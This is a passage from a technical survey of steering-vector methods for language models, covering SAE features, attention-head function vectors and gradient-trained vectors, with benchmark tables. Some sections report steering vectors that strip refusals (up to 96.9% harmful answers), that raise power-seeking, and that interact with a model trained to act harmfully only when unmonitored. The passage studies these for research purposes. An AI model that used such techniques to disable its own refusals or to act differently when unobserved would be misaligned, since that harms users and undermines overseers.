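| Model | Mean difference | Single feature | Fitted map, one target feature | Fitted map, several target features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.140 | 0.365 | 0.470 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.347 | 0.398 |

On the smaller model, their method was best on eight of the nine topics. On the larger one, it was best on four, and the plain mean difference was best on anger, Christianity and conspiracy. They also tuned the number of features for each topic, between one and eight, which gave their method a setting the other methods lacked.

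Features with a negative Δz usually made steering worse, so the final method leaves them out. Soo and colleagues' explanation is that the positive features for a concept resemble one another, while the negative ones can be about almost anything. For praise, the positive features were mostly about encouragement and admiration, while the negative ones covered criticism, crime, sarcasm and fatigue. Suppressing all of these at once may remove language that the model needs. Even on the positive list, the largest weight went to a feature for sentence openers and the fifth largest to one for mathematical notation, which suggests that with ten sentences a side, the weights still reflect many accidental differences between the two sets.

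Soo and colleagues also measured how much steering damages Gemma-2-2B's general abilities. With every method, scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed near normal up to a strength of about 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150. The best strength for the love vector was 80, so steering that looks coherent over 32 tokens may still impair some of the model's knowledge.

### Measuring whether effects add

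A fitted map of this kind assumes that the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects. For small pushes, that is a safe assumption. If u₁ and u₂ are two small additions to the hidden state, the output changes by about

u₁ · ∇F + u₂ · ∇F

and neither term depends on the other. With larger pushes, the first addition changes how the later layers respond to the second.

To test how two features combine, a researcher can switch each one on or off and record the rise in a measure of the wanted behaviour for each of the four combinations. The interaction is the effect of both features together minus the sum of their separate effects.

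| Case | Neither | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both | Interaction | Additivity residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly additive | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.03 |
| Redundant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.33 |
| Too much together | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −4 | 0.80 |

The last column uses a measure from *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026). It is the share of the variation between combinations that the best formula with one fixed effect per feature leaves unexplained. In the first row, that formula is 0.25, plus 1.5 if feature 1 is on, plus 2.5 if feature 2 is on. It predicts 0.25, 1.75, 2.75 and 4.25, missing by 0.25 each time. The mean squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the four results is 2.19, so the ratio is 0.03. Adding a term for the pair would make the fit exact in all three rows, because the formula would then have four coefficients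 for four combinations.

Interactions change the weights that a steering vector ought to have. Suppose the third row holds for intermediate weights too, so that the effect is

2w₁ + 3w₂ − 4w₁w₂

When w₁ = 0, each unit of feature 2 adds 3 to the effect, but when w₁ = 1, each unit subtracts 1. Tests of single features cannot show that feature 2, which has the larger effect on its own, should get no positive weight once feature 1 is fully on.

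Interactions can also be positive. *PolySAE* (2026), which adds products of feature activations to an SAE's decoder, gives the example of "coffee" and "star", which together refer to Starbucks.

### Removing features and adding them

Ma and colleagues first tested additivity by ablation. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one token and removed 384 random subsets of them. They fitted the additive formula to 256 of the results and used it to predict the other 128. The tests covered Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six simple tasks, such as repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact.

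The additive formula predicted the results very well, with a median residual between 0.015 and 0.082 in all 18 combinations of model and task. The rank correlation between predicted and measured results, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, averaged 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996.

This additivity is partly specific to the SAE features. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random rotations that span the same space and have the same total, the residual was higher in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement on Mistral, it was 0.120 with the rotations and 0.022 with the SAE features. Additivity also depends on the size and location of the edit. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, consistent with the argument about small pushes. The residual was also usually lower in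 later layers, where less computation remains. On Mistral's name-copying task, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24.

These figures make additive prediction look more accurate than it would be with the usual method, which is to test each feature alone and add up the results. Ma and colleagues instead estimate each feature's effect from hundreds of combinations, so each estimate is an average over many settings of the other features. In the first row of the table above, the sum of the single tests predicts 5 for both features together, while the fitted formula predicts 4.25 and the true value is 4. In general, the sum of single tests can't have a smaller squared error over all combinations than the best additive fit, and its error can be much larger when features are redundant.

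Steering was far less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that CorrSteer had selected by correlation for the MMLU-Pro benchmark on Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer between 12 and 30, and kept their published weights. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions with each of 1,024 random combinations of these features, using half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

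| | Additive formula | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank fidelity, ablation | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Rank fidelity, steering | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Unexplained variation, steering | 0.642 | 0.389 |

If the accuracies were roughly normally distributed, a model with a rank fidelity of 0.587 would pick the better of two random combinations about 71% of the time, and the pairwise model would do so about 79% of the time.

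The gap between the two experiments can't be attributed to steering itself, because the experiments differ in many ways. The ablations edit one layer, while the steering vectors are added at 16 layers, so each early addition changes the hidden states to which all the later vectors are added. The ablations are measured with a smooth score, while steering is measured by the number of correct answers, which changes in jumps. Additions can also push the hidden state further from its usual values than removals do.

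Adding pairwise terms lowered rank fidelity in four of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, including law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The pairwise formula has 137 coefficients, and a score based on 100 questions per subject may be too coarse to estimate them. In chemistry, the same formula raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71. In engineering, the additive formula had already reached 0.87.

Predictions get less accurate as the number of features grows. In a smaller run, the additive formula left 26% of the variation unexplained with six features, 50% with eight and 78% with 16. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of features, from 15 pairs with six features to 120 with 16 and 4,950 with 100. Many SAE methods use about 100 features, and fitting a pairwise model to that many would take far more steering runs than anyone has reported for these methods.

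### One feature or several

If features that represent the same concept are redundant, adding more of them should help little. An attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct mention the Eiffel Tower in all its answers fits this pattern. It used eight features from layers 11, 15, 19 and 23 that clearly fired on the Eiffel Tower, and an automatic search tuned their strengths, guided mainly by AxBench's harmonic mean. Steering with two of the features, or with all eight, scored only marginally higher than steering with a single one from layer 15. Fluency and instruction-following improved a little, and the concept rating fell slightly. Redundancy would explain this, but the search may also have missed the best strengths, because the scores are noisy and eight strengths are a lot to tune at once.

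Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that adding features can make steering less effective. Their goal was to make models follow a supplied document when it contradicts what the models have memorised. On Gemma-2-9B, several single features at layers 30 and 31 each corrected more answers than steering with all the features that a correlation-like score selected in the layer. The best feature sometimes ranked low on that score, so a method that selects features by rank has to include many weak ones to reach it.

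Zhang and colleagues choose which features to combine by measuring how they interact. They steer with each candidate feature alone and record which features in the same and later layers rise the most. Features that many others raise count as key features. They then find the layer with the strongest key feature and steer with the key features there and in earlier layers. On Gemma-2-9B this left eight features, which worked better together than any one of them did alone. Across three models, the method improved accuracy by 18% on average over the best method that steers with large sets. The interactions looked much the same when measured on 10 examples as on 200, so measuring them takes far fewer runs than a full pairwise model. The procedure doesn't estimate how much any pair gains or loses from being combined, though, and it still tests features one at a time to find the key layer.

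Somewhat larger sets worked better in other studies. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) steered on a dataset about a model's survival instinct. Success was low with about five features or fewer, exceeded that of the mean difference at 13, peaked at 15 to 20 and then declined. Liu and colleagues saw success level off or fall only after hundreds of features. The best number evidently depends on the task and on how the method ranks its features, so researchers have to find it by steering with sets of different sizes.

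Whole steering vectors combine imperfectly as well. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built mean-difference vectors for 36 writing styles on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and applied up to four at once. They tried summing the vectors after removing their overlap, placing each at a different layer, and two kinds of averaging. With every method, the styles became much weaker as more vectors were added, and settings that strengthened the styles made the text less coherent. Averaging would cause some of the weakening even if effects added perfectly, since an average of four vectors gives each one a quarter of its strength. The other two methods don't divide the strengths, so averaging can't explain their losses.

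## Attention-head outputs as components

An attention head moves information to the current token from that token and the ones before it. It gives each of those tokens a share of its attention, averages vectors read from them according to the shares, and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. A head's output is therefore already a term in the sum that makes up the hidden state, and it can serve as a component without an SAE. Averaging head j's output at the last token of many prompts that show some property gives a vector āⱼ, and the steering vector is

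v = w₁ā₁ + w₂ā₂ + … + w_J ā_J

where J is the number of heads, for instance 448 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The averages keep their natural lengths, so a weight of 1 adds as much as the head usually writes. Researchers have set the weights from probe accuracy, from measured effects on the output, and by gradient descent.

### Heads chosen by probe accuracy

Inference-time intervention is a method for making a model's answers more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a separate probe on the output of every head in LLaMA-7B. Each probe had to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%. They kept the 48 most accurate heads and shifted the output of each one by

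ασθ

where θ is a direction of length 1 in the head's output, σ is the standard deviation of the output along θ, and α is a strength shared by all the heads. With α = 15, a head with σ = 0.2 gets a push of 3 and a head with σ = 0.05 gets a push of 0.75. The other heads get a weight of zero. Within a layer the pushes add up to one constant vector, so the method amounts to adding a fixed steering vector at each layer that contains a chosen head. Both the choice of heads and their weights are observational.

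They tried both the probe's direction and the mean difference between the head's outputs on true and false answers as θ, and tuned α separately for each. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model can be perfectly truthful by always saying "I have no comment". The divergence measures how much steering changes the next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

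| Edit to LLaMA-7B | α | Score (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random direction | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Probe direction | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |
| Mean difference, all heads | 5 | 35.4 | 0.08 |
| Mean difference, single entries with the largest probe weights | 15 | 39.2 | 1.95 |

The mean difference gained 11.8 points and the probe direction 4.3, but the mean difference also had over four times the side effect. If the benefit grows in proportion to the push and the divergence grows with the square of the push, weakening the mean difference until its divergence was 0.06 would leave a gain of between 5 and 6 points, only slightly more than the probe's. Most of the mean difference's lead seems to come from the stronger push that can be applied before the answers become uninformative. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at matched side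 effects, on the whole hidden state, also favoured directions near the mean difference.

Choosing heads also helped, since shifting all of them gained only 4.9 points. This shows that a subset can beat the full set, but not that probe accuracy picks the best 48. The vectors built from TruthfulQA raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 35.7% to 40.2% without further tuning, so their benefit wasn't limited to handling trick questions.

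### Heads chosen by their effect on the answer

A model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", it writes "bad". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the task from the examples to the point where the model answers. They first averaged each head's output over 100 prompts with ten correct examples, which gives ā for that head and task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer revealed the task, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by ā. A head's average indirect effect (AIE) is the average rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

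AIE = average over tasks and shuffled prompts of [P(y with the head's output replaced by ā) − P(y)]

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30 on one prompt and from 0.40 to 0.45 on another, the effects are 0.20 and 0.05, and their average is 0.125. This is the earlier patching test applied to a whole head instead of an SAE feature.

On GPT-J, Todd and colleagues averaged over 18 tasks and kept the ten heads with the highest AIE. These heads attended mostly to the example answers. The function vector for a task is the plain sum of their average outputs,

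v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

so every chosen head has a weight of 1 and every other head a weight of 0. The AIE decides which heads enter the sum but has no influence on how much each contributes. For most tasks the benefit of adding heads levelled off at about ten.

The vector was added to the last token's hidden state at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French, counting only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when it sees ten correct examples.

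| Added to GPT-J | Prompt with shuffled examples | Prompt with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average hidden state of the task prompts | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The ten heads carry the task far better than the whole hidden state does, presumably because the hidden state also contains everything else about the prompts. A mean difference would have been a stronger baseline because it subtracts much of that shared content. The function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it.

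A function vector apparently starts a computation in the later layers rather than directly adding the answer. To produce antonyms by addition alone, the same vector would have to turn the representation of "big" into that of "small" and "small" back into "big", and no nonzero vector can do both. When Todd and colleagues added the vector in the last layers, where little computation remains, the effect fell to nearly nothing.

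Function vectors can also be combined with negative weights. For a list of countries, the vector for "name the capital of the last one" should equal the vector for "copy the last item", plus the one for "name the capital of the first", minus the one for "copy the first". This combination reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task and 32% for GPT-J with ten examples in the prompt. It failed at translating the last item into French, scoring 6% compared with 16% for the extracted vector.

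### A fitted weight for every head

Equal weights are a strong assumption, since a head with an AIE of 0.30 and a head with an AIE of 0.03 count the same if both make the top ten. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, also argue that keeping only a few heads throws away small contributions from the rest. Their learned task vector gives every head its own weight and builds a separate vector for each layer from that layer's heads:

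v_ℓ = w_ℓ₁ā_ℓ₁ + w_ℓ₂ā_ℓ₂ + … 

With all of these vectors in place as the model runs, gradient descent adjusts the 448 weights to raise the probability of the correct answer on prompts with shuffled examples. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The weights are interventional because they are fitted to the effect of the vectors on the model's output.

Across 15 tasks with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged 3% accuracy unaided, 24% with function vectors and 41% with the fitted weights. The fitted weights were more accurate than function vectors on every task except picking out the name of a place in a sentence, where they reached 27.3% and function vectors reached 37.9%.

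This doesn't prove that unequal weights caused the improvement, because the learned vectors also use all the heads and act at every layer, while a function vector uses ten heads and acts at one. The learned vectors also needed far more computation. The AIE ranking for GPT-J takes about 200,000 patched runs (448 heads, 18 tasks, 25 prompts each) and is used for every task. Saglam and colleagues trained for about 120,000 steps of 256 prompts, or some 31 million runs with gradients, on each task.

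The weights are hard to interpret. Saglam and colleagues report that they always lay between −3 and 3 and showed no meaningful pattern. But they initialized the weights randomly from a standard normal distribution, which already puts 99.7% of values in that range. The final values may therefore depend a good deal on the starting ones, particularly for heads that hardly affect the answer.

The best evidence for fitting head weights comes from outside language. Saglam and colleagues took small GPT-2 models that had learned to infer numerical functions from examples, and gave them prompts longer than any in their training, where their predictions become inaccurate. Fitting 96 head weights reduced the error to about its level at the training length. Function vectors helped a little with linear functions, and fine-tuning about 196,000 parameters with LoRA didn't notably help.

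### Heads that encode a concept in every format

If heads chosen by their effect represent "antonym" in general, their outputs should be similar whether the examples are in English, in French or written as multiple-choice questions. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, using seven concepts in those three formats on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

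One method looks for heads whose outputs reflect a prompt's concept regardless of its format, by comparing each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. A head's score is the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of its outputs and a label for whether the two prompts share a concept. A head therefore scores highly if its outputs are more similar for prompts that share a concept, whatever their formats. Computing the score requires no intervention on the model. The sum of the top-scoring heads' average outputs is called a concept vector.

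The heads that score highest on this measure are almost entirely different from those with the highest AIE. No head appeared in both top fives in any of the four models, and the top tens shared one head in Llama 8B and none in the others. The lists overlap more further down. In Llama 8B, the top hundreds shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance among the model's 1,024 heads.

Opiełka and colleagues then steered with both kinds of vector on prompts that mixed three examples of one concept with two English-to-French translations. The models tend to continue with translation, and steering should bring back the first concept. In one such prompt, Llama 70B had to respond to "salty" after a mix of antonyms and translations. Without steering, it gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, depending on the prompts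 used to build the vector.

| Format of the source prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31 and "dou" +27, which begin French words for sweet | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start a multiple-choice answer, while the concept vector worked from all three sources. The strength and number of heads were tuned on antonym prompts, so this example makes both methods look better than they usually would. Across concepts and models, though, concept vectors also gave more consistent predictions from one source format to another. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched.

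Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a task already in the prompt but couldn't start one. Opiełka and colleagues checked whether their patching test had missed the concept heads because it took outputs from prompts in the same format as the shuffled ones. They repeated the test on Llama 70B with all six pairs of different formats. Each time, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads.

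Selecting heads by causal effect finds those that can trigger a task, which selecting them only by what they represent would miss. But the outputs of these heads also carry information about the format. Subtracting their average output on other tasks in the same format might remove some of this information, much as closely matched negative examples help remove it from a mean difference.

### Heads that depart from their usual output

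Patching every head is expensive, and a cheaper test is to look for heads whose output on the task prompts differs most from what they usually write. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, estimate a head's usual output from a large sample of ordinary text. Their task prompts end in a colon, so the deviation is

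r = (average output at the final colon of the task prompts) − (expected output at a colon in ordinary text)

They rank heads by the length of r and keep the top ten. The method is close to computing a mean difference for each head, with ordinary text as the negative group. It needs one run per task prompt and no shuffled examples.

This method's agreement with the causal ranking varies by model. On GPT-J, it found seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for the past tense. Full agreement was unlikely, because Adler and colleagues' rerun of the causal method, on one task at a time, recovered only seven or eight of the ten. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods had two or three of their ten heads in common on every task. The causal method's heads were in layers 12 to 15, and the other method's were mostly in layers 6 to 9.

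On GPT-J the choice of heads made no measurable difference. Both sets gave accuracies of about 0.85 for antonyms, 0.76 for capitals and 0.97 or more for the past tense, while random sets of ten heads gave 0.00 to 0.01. On Gemma the results differed sharply. Adler and colleagues also compared summing the plain average outputs with summing the deviations r. The table gives the accuracy on prompts with no examples.

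| Task (Gemma-2-2B) | Causal heads, plain averages | Causal heads, deviations | Deviating heads, plain averages | Deviating heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

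Neither way of choosing heads is reliably better. The deviating heads failed completely on capitals and currencies, which shows that a head can behave unusually on a task's prompts without carrying the task. The causal heads nearly failed on translation. Choosing heads causally and using their deviations from their usual output worked best overall, averaging 0.58, compared with 0.38 to 0.42 for the other three combinations. Subtracting the usual output improved the causal heads' vectors on five of the six tasks and left capitals unchanged, so the plain sum in a function vector seems to include much that is unrelated to the task.

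The causal ranking also has weaknesses. It is based on how much a head restores the correct answer on a shuffled prompt, and there is less to restore when the model can already guess that answer. On Gemma, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.35 on shuffled antonym prompts and 0.04 on shuffled translation prompts. Adler and colleagues found the ranking noisier on tasks with guessable answers. Averaging over tasks also hides specialised heads, since a head with an effect of 0.18 on one of 18 tasks and none on the others has an AIE of 0.01.

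Like steering with one feature at a time, patching one head at a time misses those that work only in combination. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also points out that testing heads individually ignores how they interact, and avoids the problem by training the vector directly without using heads as components.

Finally, the test replaces one head's output at the layer where that head writes, while a function vector adds the sum of all ten heads' outputs at a single layer. On Gemma, Adler and colleagues found that adding each head's vector at its own layer instead raised accuracy from 0.44 to 0.57, averaged over the tasks and all four combinations of heads and vectors. Part of that gain could come from the two kinds of edit working best at different strengths.

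## Learning the vector by gradient descent

Gradient descent can produce a steering vector without anyone choosing its components beforehand. The researcher adds a vector v to the hidden states at one layer, runs the model on training examples, and computes a loss that is low when the output shows the wanted behaviour. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each entry of v, and many small changes produce the final vector. The model's parameters stay fixed. The entries of v are interventional weights because training sets them by how adding v affects the model's output.

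### Training on responses that show the behaviour

The plainest loss is the one from ordinary fine-tuning. For an instruction x and a response y that shows the behaviour, it is

loss = −log P(y | x, with v added)

Wu and colleagues tested this in AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2. The method averaged 0.026, the lowest of any they compared. Their own method, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), averaged 0.543. It trains one direction w, of length 1, to both detect and produce the concept.

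For each token i of a training text, ReFT-r1 computes an activation aᵢ = max(0, w · hᵢ). It takes the mean m of the k largest activations and adds m times w to every hidden state. The loss is

loss = −log P(y | x, with mw added) + λ × (sum of the activations outside the top k)

If a text's activations are 6, 4, 1 and 0 and k is 2, every token gets a push of 5 and the penalty is λ × 1. A direction that detects nothing in the training responses gives no push, so it can't make those responses more likely. The penalty keeps the activations near zero on most tokens. After training, the experimenter ignores m and adds αw, as with a mean-difference vector.

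The ReFT-r1 direction detects the concept about as well as the best probes. Its average AUROC was 0.938, against 0.942 for the mean difference and 0.940 for a linear probe, and the differences were not significant. The linear probe scored only 0.098 on steering, whereas ReFT-r1 did well at both detection and steering.

Vectors trained with the plain loss later scored much higher than 0.026. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained fixed vectors with this loss again, drawing the steering factor at random from a preset list during training and searching more widely for good training settings. These vectors averaged 0.650 on the same four sites, above ReFT-r1, so the original failure is weak evidence against the loss itself. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains the steering factor along with the vector.

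### Training on preferences

A preference loss compares two responses to the same question. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed one for steering in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* because they doubted that the hidden state at an answer letter represents the behaviour. In one test, they asked Llama 2 7B Chat about buried gold, made its response begin with the letter of the wealth-seeking answer, and added a wealth-seeking vector from contrastive activation addition. The model still advised against claiming the gold.

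Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), needs a question, a full response with the target behaviour and a full response with the opposite behaviour. Let G_T be the rise in the log-probability of the target response when v is added, and G_O the same for the opposite response. The loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−β(G_T − G_O)))

where β is a constant. On a random half of the training steps, the method subtracts v and swaps the two responses, so that −v produces the opposite behaviour.

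On Llama 2 7B Chat, adding a BiPO vector made the model answer 73% of harmful questions that it otherwise always refused, while a mean-difference vector had no effect. The power-seeking vector alone raised the model's power-seeking score from 1.67 to 2.38 on a four-point scale, and adding the wealth-seeking vector as well raised it to 2.67. The writing-style vectors of Subbiah and colleagues had weaker effects when combined, but power and wealth are closely related goals, so each vector may have strengthened the other's effect.

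BiPO did badly on AxBench, where Wu, Yu and colleagues' version averaged 0.192, lower than the mean-difference vector. They suspect that it keeps the steered model too close to the original, and the loss formula shows how this could happen. With β = 0.1, a vector that raises the target's log-probability by 8 and lowers the opposite's by 4 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.26, and the factor that scales the gradient falls by more than half. These numbers are the same whether the target response started at a log-probability of −20 or −200, but a response that started at −200 is still practically impossible at −192. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is one such response.

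Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore removed the comparison with the original model. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), uses a response y_c that contains the concept and an ordinary response y, with n_c and n tokens:

D = (β/n_c) log P(y_c | x, steered) − (1/n) log P(y | x, steered)

loss = log(1 + exp(−D))

β = max(1, log P(y | x) − log P(y_c | x))

β is calculated from the unsteered model's probabilities. If its log-probabilities are −40 for the ordinary response and −100 for the concept response, β is 60, so the concept response gets more weight the less likely it was without steering. The full loss also has a suppression term, which rewards the model for preferring the ordinary response after the component along the vector is removed from each hidden state. The training set has 72 pairs per concept.

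The table compares fixed vectors trained with each loss. The Gemma 3 results cover 100 concepts and the others 500.

| Model and layer | BiPO | Plain loss | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
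| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | not reported | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | not reported | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |

RePS beat the plain loss everywhere, but by at most 0.10, and by much less on the larger models. The trained vectors had a clearer advantage over prompting in a suppression test, where the Gemma 3 models had to avoid 20 rule-based behaviours while users told them to ignore the system prompt. The RePS vectors scored 0.870 on the 12B model and 0.734 on the 27B model, while the better of two prompt placements scored 0.427 and 0.275.

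### A network that writes the vector

Each of these methods needs a new training run for every concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single network to generate the vectors. The network starts as a copy of the steered model with the later layers removed. It takes a description of the concept as input, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and attends to the hidden states that the steered model computes for the user's prompt. A small final network turns the result into a vector, which is added to the steered model at layer 20. Training uses the plain loss, and the gradient passes through the frozen steered model into the vector-generating network.

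The training data cover about 16,000 descriptions with 72 prompts each, or some 1.15 million examples. After that, a new concept needs only a description. The scores on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were:

| Version | Concepts seen in training | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the description only | 0.512 / 0.751 | 0.373 / 0.633 |
| Also reads the user's prompt | 0.742 / 1.091 | 0.608 / 0.934 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.731 / 1.075 | 0.762 / 1.091 |

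The version of HyperSteer that takes only the description as input generates one fixed vector per concept, and it does worse than RePS at the same layer on concepts it was trained on. HyperSteer's advantage thus depends on generating a different vector for each user prompt.

### A single training example

A researcher can also train a vector on just one prompt. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* trains vectors to maximise the probability of a chosen response, minimise the probability of an unwanted one, or do both. Training on one prompt suits cases where nobody has examples of the behaviour, for instance because the model hides it.

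One experiment used a model trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The steering vector was trained on a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the test prompts where it normally behaved well, and subtracting it reversed 83.4% of the model's harmful choices. When earlier researchers tried contrastive activation addition on the same kind of model without the harmful prompts, both adding and subtracting their vector caused harmful choices.

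The results varied a lot with the training example. On Gemma-2-2B, the best of 24 vectors trained against refusal produced harmful answers to 96.9% of test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. Testing the vectors on a few held-out prompts probably helps identify the good ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a vector tuned in this way reached 93.1%.

A simplified model shows why transfer is uncertain. Suppose that a small push v changes the log-probability of the wanted response on prompt i by v · (s + uᵢ). The vector s is the same for every prompt, while uᵢ is specific to prompt i and perpendicular to s and to every other prompt's u. Training on prompt 1 moves v along s + u₁. If each uᵢ is three times as long as s, only a tenth of the effect on prompt 1 carries over to other prompts. Averaging the directions from 72 prompts shrinks the prompt-specific parts, and about 89% of the effect on those prompts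 then carries over to new ones.

In this model, two vectors trained on different prompts would have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The post also reports very low similarities between such vectors, yet some of them transferred almost perfectly. Perhaps a small shared part is enough to trigger the behaviour when the push is strong, an effect that a model of small pushes can't capture.

Choosing the training example carefully may help the vector generalise. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) picks an example near the edge of a vision-language model's knowledge, where its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The resulting vector improved answers on unseen inputs. A vector trained on one example can also generalise too widely. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, such a vector made harmful answers to unrelated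 open-ended questions more likely.

### AxBench scores across methods

Wu and colleagues originally found in 2025 that prompting beat every steering method, with an average score of 0.894. Fine-tuning came next, at 0.741 for its best variant, followed by ReFT-r1 at 0.543, the mean difference at 0.239 and a single SAE feature at 0.165. With ties counted as half a win, ReFT-r1 beat the SAE feature on 82% of concepts, and the mean difference beat the SAE feature on 59%.

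Stanford NLP keeps a leaderboard for these methods. Its April 2026 version labels the scores as win rates, but they match AxBench's 0–2 steering scores. The entries cover different layers, so the last column averages only the two models' layer 20 scores.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Leaderboard average | Layer 20 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – | 0.917 | 0.917 |
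| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 0.570 |
| Filtered SAE | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 | 0.508 | – |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.250 |
| Single SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.171 |

HyperSteer's lead over prompting shrinks to 0.014 at layer 20 and holds only for concepts from its training set. On new concepts, HyperSteer averages 0.771 and prompting averages 0.927. Filtered SAE features nearly match ReFT-r1 on the 9B model, where ReFT-r1 averages 0.516, but the filter also drops the concepts whose features barely affect the output.

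Two methods from May 2026 are not on that version of the leaderboard, and both score above prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, train their vectors to imitate a prompt. They run the model on the same response with and without a prompt that asks for the concept, and the difference in hidden states shows what the prompt does at each token. The loss is the squared distance between the steered hidden states and the prompted ones. Prompts change some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, so the strength varies by token:

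h′ = h + α max(0, w · h + b) z

This method scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model with a separate w, b and z trained for every layer. A fixed vector at layer 20, trained with the same loss, scored 0.903 on the 9B model, about the same as RePS, but only 0.311 on the 2B model.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vector with a network that moves the hidden state in three steps, each based on the concept's description and the state the previous step produced. On new concepts it scored 1.015 and 1.113, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. With a single step, the score on the 2B model fell to 0.837. The methods that beat prompting here all adapt the edit to the text.

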